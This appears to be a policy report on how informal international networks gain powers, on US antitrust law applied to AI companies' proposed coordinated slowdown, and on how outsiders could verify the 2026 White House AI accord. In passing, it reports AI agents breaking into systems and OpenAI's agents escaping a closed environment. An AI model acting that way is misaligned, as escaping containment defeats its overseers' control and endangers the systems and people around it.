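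The Proliferation Security Initiative fits their description. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to release it because they had no legal basis for seizing the cargo. The United States launched the initiative the next year, outside the UN. In 2005, governments added a protocol to a maritime treaty, making it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction by ship and setting out procedures for boarding. The informal group continued alongside these stronger official rules.

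### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The nuclear suppliers were also responding to a failure. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already required its members to place conditions on nuclear exports, but France, an important supplier, had not joined, so the United States wanted a forum that France would attend.

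Seven suppliers of nuclear technology began meeting secretly in London in 1975: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. France wanted the talks kept confidential, and secrecy also spared the group an immediate argument with their buyers. In January 1976, the seven exchanged letters accepting common guidelines. A buyer of any item on their "trigger list" had to promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive and let IAEA inspectors check. Members also agreed to be cautious about selling the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

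By 1977 the group had 15 members. They sent their guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978. Outsiders could now read the rules, but many developing countries still objected that a club of sellers had written them. These countries pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology.

The full group did not meet again until 1991, the year that inspectors began to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought equipment that also had ordinary industrial uses, and the trigger list did not cover it. In 1992 the suppliers agreed to control such equipment. They also agreed that countries without nuclear weapons would have to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, not just the imported items, to receive most nuclear exports.

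The group now has 48 member governments but still no treaty or permanent secretariat. Japan's mission in Vienna handles its paperwork. Its rules have legal force because governments write them into national law. In 2006 the Security Council also used the suppliers' lists to define which goods countries could not sell to Iran.

This history suggests that informal groups do not always weaken official ones. The suppliers needed inspections they could not carry out themselves, so they created more work for IAEA inspectors. But a treaty would have brought the buyers into the negotiations, and the suppliers had little reason to let them in. Without a treaty, the members could also change a rule by agreeing among themselves. In 2008, after American lobbying, they exempted India from the requirement for full inspections, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

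### From Financial Stability Forum to Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Forum also began after a crisis, the financial panic that spread through Asia in 1997 and reached Russia in 1998. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, head of the German central bank, how to improve coordination. National regulators and international bodies each watched part of the financial system, so he recommended that they meet regularly to look for risks across all of it.

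The new forum first met in April 1999. It brought together officials from the G7 countries, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and groups that set financial standards. A few other financial centres, including Singapore and Hong Kong, soon joined. China, India and Brazil had no seats. The forum had a small staff at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and no power to make a government act on its advice.

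The Financial Stability Forum did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. In November of that year, G20 leaders called for it to admit more emerging economies, whose help they needed in the recovery. The remaining G20 members joined in March 2009, along with Spain and the European Commission. In April the leaders renamed it the Financial Stability Board and widened its mandate, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

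A charter followed in September 2009. Members promised to apply international financial standards and undergo peer reviews that draw on IMF and World Bank assessments. In 2013 the board became an association under Swiss law, which gave it its own legal identity. But its charter still creates no legal rights or obligations, and the Bank for International Settlements hosts its staff. Roger (2016) still counts it as informal in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*.

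The board is therefore a partial answer to Cairncross's argument about speed. Governments can quickly strengthen an existing body if they do not need legislatures to ratify a treaty. They gave the board a wider membership, more staff and regular reviews, but kept the power to enforce its standards at the national level.

### How often informal organisations gain powers

Some informal groups become treaty organisations. The Shanghai Five became the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001, signed a charter in 2002 and opened a secretariat in Beijing in 2004. By then border disputes were less of an obstacle, and China was willing to host and promote a permanent body.

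Informal groups do not usually seem to become formal organisations. Roger counted 14 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1960, 31 in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up about a third of all intergovernmental organisations. Growth in the number of formal organisations slowed after the 1970s. If informal groups were mostly early versions of formal ones, the number of formal organisations should have kept rising as the groups matured. Roger's totals do not show how many groups converted, but they fit better with states choosing informality for the long term. Vabulas and Snidal's finding that few informal organisations disappear also fits better with that explanation.

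A group can also gain powers without a treaty, as the Financial Stability Board did. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why members delegate more authority to informal groups, even though one of the main attractions of these groups is that members delegate little to them. The nuclear and financial cases suggest that members do so after a failure, and mainly for tasks they cannot perform well alone.

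Scholars who explain informal groups by their speed, flexibility and secrecy expect governments to choose the type of organisation that suits the problem. A large membership, conflicting interests and a strong temptation to cheat favour a formal organisation, because an independent body can monitor members and perhaps punish them. If the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, then on this theory the need for enforcement favours a formal body, even though the pace of change favours an informal one.

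Roger doubts that governments choose so carefully. Regional organisations working on the same problem, such as money laundering or banking, often differ in how formal they are. He argues that politicians may choose an informal organisation to get round opponents at home, and that independent officials may choose one to keep control of their foreign dealings. When states disagree, the most powerful often decide. In his statistical analysis of organisations created between 1950 and 2005, the nature of the problem had some influence on how formal they were, but domestic politics and officials' autonomy in powerful states also had a large influence.

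Roger's theory closely fits the American position on AI. A president can make an informal commitment without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. A treaty would also limit the officials who now decide which foreign institutes see a new model. On his account, better arguments for a UN convention will achieve little unless they change what powerful governments can accept at home.

### What would have to change for AI

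The nuclear and financial histories suggest five conditions that help a group acquire stronger rules or powers. AI meets some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear suppliers | Financial Stability Board | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A failure exposes the gap** | India's test; Iraq's purchases | The 2008 crisis | Break-ins by AI agents, but no disaster on the scale of 2008 |
| **Leading powers agree** | Yes, on export rules | Yes, through the G20 | No; China favours a global system and the US rejects one |
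| **Official bodies can help** | IAEA inspectors | IMF and World Bank assessors | National institutes test models; no international inspectors |
| **Members need outsiders** | Little; sellers could refuse to sell | Yes; emerging economies mattered to the recovery | Partly; outsiders have markets and key suppliers |
| **No ratification needed** | Yes | Yes | Yes for a G20 agreement; no for a convention |

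Disagreement between the leading powers is the largest obstacle. The Soviet Union and the United States cooperated to control nuclear exports during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China have agreed to exchange news of AI incidents, which suggests a similar shared interest, but only between the two of them. Countries outside that arrangement also have some influence. The Netherlands, for example, which signed the September declaration, is home to the leading maker of machines for printing advanced chips.

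Britain's plan for the G20 resembles the financial route more than the UN one. Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree on human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain did not sign the declaration, but in November it agreed with Norway to look for ways their AI initiatives could support cooperation in multilateral forums, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

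There is little evidence so far that private groups caused the decline in official attention to AI safety. The summits and the institutes' network had both moved away from safety months before the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI became public. The plan looks more like a response to weak official forums than a cause of their weakness, though it could give governments a reason not to strengthen them.

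Company groups also need a different route to official status, because companies cannot turn their own agreements into treaties. American auditing offers a precedent. Until 2002, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards and largely supervised itself. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public board to inspect and discipline auditors. In 2003 the board temporarily adopted the profession's existing standards, so the accountants' technical work survived even though they no longer controlled its enforcement. AI companies could make a similar transfer easier by writing standards that a regulator could apply to any developer, including those outside their group.

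## The case against private agreements between rivals

A standard written by AI companies is an agreement between competitors until a regulator takes it over. Such agreements are suspect under American law, and officials and paying customers objected on those grounds within days of Dario Amodei's appeal for a slowdown in September 2026. They argue that customers benefit when each company fears that a rival will offer something better or sooner, and that an agreement to hold back removes that fear, whatever the companies' motives. If the agreement is private, customers may not know what they have lost.

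### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without asking whether they did harm. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group, and good intentions are no defence. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of two AI companies that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. A court could still treat this as price fixing.

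Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved it with less harm. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, most disputes over a joint slowdown would be decided by whether the court applies this test or condemns the agreement outright, because a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that is condemned outright.

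Safety is a difficult defence to make, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who bid low would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could still argue that a common safety test helps customers compare products, but they would have more trouble arguing that competition itself is too dangerous.

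The Justice Department can bring criminal charges for antitrust violations, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million customers for a year, they would lose $120 million and could collect the full $360 million in damages from any one of the companies.

### When parallel statements become an agreement

A company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1, and neither do several companies that independently decide to slow down at the same time. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused local telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding, and the customers had not alleged enough facts to suggest an agreement.

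The same reasoning applies to public statements. If four chief executives say that the industry should slow down, they have expressed an opinion, and each is still free to race. But companies can make an agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator had sent eight film distributors a letter, addressed to all eight, asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that knowingly joining a common plan was enough to count as an agreement. An essay that proposes a slowdown, followed by three public endorsements, looks a little like that letter, and the resemblance would be closer if the companies then slowed down.

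Courts also look for conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing ahead whatever its rivals do, so restraint by several at once looks more like the result of a deal. In an assurance game, a company that trusts its rivals to slow down has its own reason to do the same and doesn't need a deal.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that gets close to human-level AI before it does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but a rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

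### Sharing a flaw, adopting a test and delaying a release

Suppose company A discovers a way around its model's safeguards and warns B and C, whose models may have the same flaw. Each company repairs its own product, and they compete as before. Felstead thinks incident reports and joint safety testing are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The danger arises if A also tells B and C that the repair will delay its next model by two months, because they then know they can take their time.

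Some lawyers see an antitrust risk even in defensive work. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model so they could look for security flaws. CEI, a free-market think tank, quotes a warning that the project could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. One possible objection is that members could fix their products before competitors outside the group could fix theirs.

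Suppose the three companies adopt the same test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and each decides for itself what to do about a bad score. Courts usually judge common standards like this one under the rule of reason. In 2004 Congress guaranteed this treatment to organisations that develop standards openly, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The guarantee covers these organisations but not the companies that take part in them.

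Companies can use a safety standard to keep out a rival. In the early 1980s, a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury found one of the steel companies liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1988. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, therefore asks for favourable treatment only for safety standards that "remain open and nondiscriminatory". The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be easier to defend if developers of open models helped to write its tests.

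The third case is an agreement not to release a model before a certain date or until it passes the test. This limits output directly and carries the most risk. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for companies to pause, and Felstead considers how antitrust law would treat each.

| Type of pause | What the companies do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
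| **Contract** | They promise one another to pause when a model fails a test | Considerable risk of outright condemnation |
| **Shared auditor** | Each promises the auditor to pause if its own or another company's model fails | Risky, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| **Legal requirement** | They obey a law or regulation | No violation |

Having rivals hire the same auditor separately does not solve the problem, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside each company avoids this, because each company can admit them and act on what they find without promising its rivals anything.

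### A narrow waiver, or none

Amodei had recognized the legal problem. He wrote that the US government should mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

OpenAI disagreed. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google. He compared the talks to airlines helping one another on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Earlier that month he had written that OpenAI would help build industry standards "with or without government support" to complement mandatory federal rules, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

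Lehane and Amodei may have had different discussions in mind. Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, for which the airline comparison works well, since airlines can share reports of near misses. Amodei also wanted to discuss limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Those are much closer to limits on output, and airlines cannot agree to fly fewer planes.

A narrower proposal than Amodei's, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. By mid-September lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, according to a person cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The proposal would protect companies for sharing vulnerabilities, but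 not for agreeing to a delay.

In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, and are seeking triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

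The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

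Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs date the start of the coordination to the employees' July statement, whose signers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This could help the plaintiffs argue that no company would have slowed down alone. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

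The public replies look too vague to prove much on their own, since nobody named a speed or a date. The subscribers would also have to show that they got less for their money than they would have without an agreement, which is hard when the products keep improving. The private talks may help them more, because Lehane confirmed that the three companies had been meeting for several weeks, which is evidence of direct contact between rivals. If the case gets far enough, the subscribers can demand records of what the companies discussed.

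The rulings reported by mid-November concerned procedure, not whether the companies had made an agreement. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate the company, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

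Other plaintiffs wanted the companies to do much more than slow down. On 12 November, non-profit groups sued the same four companies and Meta, asking a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI. The groups argued that the companies had no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predicted, according to Atkins (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*.

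### What officials and antitrust experts said

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He accused the AI companies of seeking barriers to protect them from challengers. He also doubted their sincerity because they were asking for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His concern about the combination makes sense because regulation can make it more expensive to enter a market, and an exemption would let the companies already there compete less.

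A legal analysis on Mondaq collects the views of three other current and former officials. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under President Biden, argued that existing law covers dangerous products and makes no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, said companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

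Officials from two very different administrations therefore agreed that the companies did not need a special exemption. But they were mostly talking about work such as sharing information about threats, so companies that want to agree on a pause can take little reassurance from what they said.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the expert panel for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) how antitrust law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought AI developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent serious risks, and preferred regulation.

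One expert objected to weighing safety against competition. Antitrust agencies have no special knowledge of AI risk, and the ruling against the engineers may forbid them to do this. If safety could excuse a loss of competition, other industries would propose their own social goals as excuses. This expert still wanted the agencies to issue guidance, because they can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers are not a survey of the profession. They do match the view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, where Miller, an antitrust lawyer, says he thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

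### What official guidance can do

A company that is unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI companies have avoided asking because they fear the last answer, which would draw attention to the plan without resolving their uncertainty. Even a favourable letter offers limited protection, because the department can change its mind and state governments and customers can still sue.

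Woodward had a broader model in mind. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement telling companies they could usually share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. It covered technical details, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it, but not prices, costs, output or business plans. The next year Congress went further and exempted such exchanges from antitrust law in a temporary statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

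A similar statement would suit much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members already share. It would not help companies that want to discuss how fast to train models, which capabilities to build or when to release them. A company can receive a warning about a malicious program and still compete as hard as before, but promising to wait means competing less.

In 2000, the agencies also issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024 over Ferguson's dissent, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). They were working on a new version in the summer of 2026, according to *The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, has asked the agencies to cover safety testing in it.

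Restoring the old text would not be enough. Under that text, a joint project was presumed lawful if the partners together held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have trouble meeting either condition.

### Felstead's proposal

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants Congress to build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce the $360 million in the earlier example to $120 million. The law does not cover agreements to restrict output, so he would amend it to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability. The companies would have to use a transparent,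 reviewable process with a time limit.

He also suggests a new exemption for sharing information about frontier AI risks, modelled on the cybersecurity law. Without waiting for Congress, the agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, and the Justice Department could invite companies to ask for business reviews.

The conditions on a pause address the main fear about private agreements. Companies would struggle to run a cartel through a 60-day pause that began with a published test result and that an official could end. They could still abuse it if they wrote the test and chose the auditor themselves. A regulator with enough knowledge to check them might do better to order the pause, which would need no antitrust exemption. But no American regulator clearly has the power to order a pause, and Congress might find it easier to permit one than to create that power.

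The amendment also has a gap. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh effects on competition, and the 1978 ruling suggests that improved safety is not such an effect. Congress would probably have to tell judges explicitly that they could consider whether an agreement reduces risk.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former Trump official, called the companies' appeal a possible bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out new competitors. A safety rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million.

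AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* applies this argument to the White House accord. The accord's signers already had the safety teams and outside evaluations it describes, whereas smaller developers would have to create them if it became law. This is a fair warning about the possible effects of such a law, but weaker evidence about the signers' motives, because companies that sincerely believed in those precautions would also have adopted them before anyone else.

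Lawmakers can avoid much of the harm by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of capability, so that a start-up with a weaker model pays nothing, and by funding the testing publicly. These measures help less if a small developer has a model near the frontier and had no part in writing the test.

Sacks's challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down first is a weak test of their sincerity, because even a sincere company would hesitate if it expected its rivals to keep racing.

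### Should each company answer for its own products?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks each company should make its own products safe, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposes a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Their position avoids the antitrust problem. It also makes responsibility clear, since a company cannot excuse a dangerous product by saying it met the industry's standard.

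OpenAI gave them some support when it paused training for a second time in September without waiting for its rivals, though again only after its agents had escaped a closed environment. Huang also has a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing.

The main reply is that a company may not bear the full cost of its mistakes. For example, a company worth $500 billion might be deciding whether to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If waiting would cost it $10 billion, it does better to release the model, even though society as a whole would be better off if it waited. Those harmed may also not be its customers. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity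 test.

This reply shows why someone outside the company may need to set limits, but that outsider does not have to be a group of its competitors. A law could require insurance or testing and leave each company to comply on its own.

### Into public bodies or out of sight

Antitrust law gives companies several reasons to work through public bodies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to lobby together for regulation, even if it would hurt their competitors. Legal protection also tends to require openness. When research partners notify the government to limit the antitrust damages they could owe, the agencies publish a notice about the project. The Defense Production Act, which Felstead mentions as another possible route, protects some voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Federal officials must chair the meetings where companies develop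 these agreements and keep a full transcript. In 2020, the government used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

The lawsuit gives companies a reason to be more secretive. The plaintiffs built their case from executives' public statements and cited a request for permission as evidence of guilt. A careful lawyer would now advise a chief executive to say less in public. But complete secrecy would also be dangerous, because the Justice Department can spare the first cartel member to confess from criminal prosecution. Each company would have to trust its rivals not to confess first.

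Antitrust law may therefore influence which tasks companies coordinate themselves and which they leave to legislation. The reported tasks of the planned standards authority do not include speed limits, which Amodei has since put among his principles for legislation. Antitrust risk would explain this, although the companies may simply have found standards easier to agree on. Sharing vulnerabilities carries so little legal risk that companies can do it privately, without seeking legal protection and the publicity that comes with it. If Congress does not limit speed, companies can still watch one another's releases and slow down when their rivals do. That would be legal as long as they made no agreement, and outsiders would have no document to inspect.

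## Can anyone check what an informal network agreed and did?

Without a document to inspect, outsiders can't tell what a network promised or whether its members did it. A published agreement helps only if somebody can compare it with what happens inside the companies. Members can't easily check on each other either, so each has to trust rivals that might gain by cheating.

### When it pays to keep a promise

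A company that cared only about money would keep a promise if p × L > G, where p is the chance that cheating would be detected, L is what the company would then lose, and G is what it could gain by cheating.

Suppose three AI companies agree to stop training larger models for six months, and one of them could make $2 billion by secretly carrying on. If everyone found out, it would keep the $2 billion but lose $5 billion: $3 billion because its rivals would start racing again, and $2 billion because customers and governments would cancel contracts. The chance of detection then has to be above 40% for the company to keep its word. These figures are invented, as are the chances in the table.

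| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Loss | Chance × loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-reports** | 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| **Resident evaluators who publish** | 60% | $5 billion | $3 billion | No |
| **Resident evaluators who tell only the members** | 60% | $3 billion | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| **Resident evaluators with no access to one data centre** | 10% there | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

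If companies report on themselves, a breach is discovered only if somebody leaks it, so a company would have to stand to lose more than $20 billion to be deterred from cheating. Evaluators who work inside the company can watch for large training jobs and question the staff, so a much smaller potential loss is enough to deter cheating.

If the evaluators report only to the other members, customers and governments never hear about a breach, so they don't cancel any contracts over it. And a company that knows which data centre the evaluators can't enter will do its secret training there, however thoroughly they inspect the others.

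Executives who think racing would end in disaster need less deterring from breaking an agreement, as in the assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. But rivals can't see what these executives believe, so they would still want to check whether the executives kept the agreement.

### Why members may know more than outsiders

Companies in a network can show each other records in confidence, and they have staff who can understand those records. But they may prefer to keep a breach quiet, because publicity could bring lawsuits or new laws for all of them. All three companies could also end the pause together by resuming training in the fourth month. Each would know, and none would have a reason to complain, while the public would still believe they had paused.

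How much a clean report should reassure the public depends on who controls publication. Suppose 30 of 100 companies are cheating, and evaluators catch 18 of them, miss 12 and never accuse an honest company. If the evaluators publish everything they find, 82 companies get a clean report, and the chance that any one of those is cheating is about 15%, down from 30%. If companies can block unfavourable reports, all 100 look clean and the chance stays at 30%.

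### The Proliferation Security Initiative and the BBC China

Governments have had similar trouble showing what they achieved through the Proliferation Security Initiative, the American-led effort to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. A participant that learns of a suspicious cargo tells a country with legal power over the shipment, such as the exporting country, the country of the next port or a state whose airspace a plane must cross. That country decides for itself whether to act. Boese (2005) points out in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* that the initiative gives governments no new powers or duties.

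More than 90 countries had joined the initiative by 2008, although it had no staff or budget of its own. *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* (Boese, 2008) describes a group of experts from 20 of these countries who usually met three or four times a year and decided on matters such as joint exercises. The United States had also signed eight agreements that sped up permission to search ships registered elsewhere.

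Within months of the Proliferation Security Initiative's launch in May 2003, American officials were claiming successes that they said they could not describe without exposing intelligence sources. In 2005, Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, counted 11 successful efforts with ten partners in nine months, but gave few details. That count is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts were made. The participants could not check the full record either. American officials acknowledged in 2008 that even they did not know about every operation, because participants kept some secret from each other.

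The best-known claim concerns the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying uranium centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya in October 2003. American and British intelligence suspected the cargo and contacted Germany and Italy, whose authorities intercepted the ship. Libya gave up its secret weapons programmes that December. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said the seizure had played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision. He and Rice both credited the initiative.

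John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, told Boese in 2005 that the operation was "separate" from the initiative. He said it came out of earlier work to track the black market run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. A foreign official who knew the operation also said it was carried out "in the spirit of PSI" but was not a PSI operation. Rice then softened her claim, saying only that the initiative had provided a "framework for action". Another American official, Stephen Rademaker, thought it was impossible to say whether any particular seizure was part of the initiative.

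Wolf's account is more convincing because he had held the relevant job, he was contradicting the administration he had served, and the initiative was only about four months old when the ship was stopped. The new contacts may still have made Germany and Italy quicker to help. The original claim has nonetheless persisted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, which attributes the interception to "a group of PSI nations".

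In 2008 the US government described five other cases without naming the countries that had acted. In one, a European government refused an export licence for coolers that Iran could have used in a heavy-water reactor. In another, a country closed its airspace to a Syrian plane bound for North Korea. Four of the five transactions already conflicted with national or international law, so Boese thought nobody could know whether governments would have stopped them without the initiative. One American official defined a success as any time "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". Every seizure counts under that definition, including the kind that Germany and others had made before 2003.

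Outsiders could therefore confirm that some seizures took place, but not what the network had contributed. Much of that could have been learned from a dated log of who asked whom for help and through which channel. Governments could have released the log years later, once the sources were no longer at risk.

### The White House accord

The AI companies' accord with the White House has the opposite problem. Its text is public, but nobody outside the companies can yet see much of what they are doing to comply. President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control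 that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
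4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

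The accord contains no penalties. It also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) noted. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could pass audits based on very different tests, and the public could not compare the results.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies were "really going to be policing each other". That would be member verification, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. The companies had already taken or promised some of the measures, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed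 accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), so it will be hard to tell how much the accord itself changes.

On 3 December, officials and the companies met to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

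These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, reporters can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the committee has met. But a company could meet every deadline with weak standards and an undemanding auditor. It sets its own standards, and the announced timetable doesn't require it to publish them or the auditor's findings.

An earlier set of White House commitments had similar weaknesses. In July 2023, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised the Biden administration that they would do internal and external security testing and share information about risks. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* later asked 16 signers whether they would keep their promises under Trump, and only a handful explicitly said yes. Some companies had published updates, and reporters had found progress on testing and security, but less on public reporting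 of what the models could do. It was unclear whether the companies had done any of this because of the pledge, and there is similar doubt about the BBC China case.

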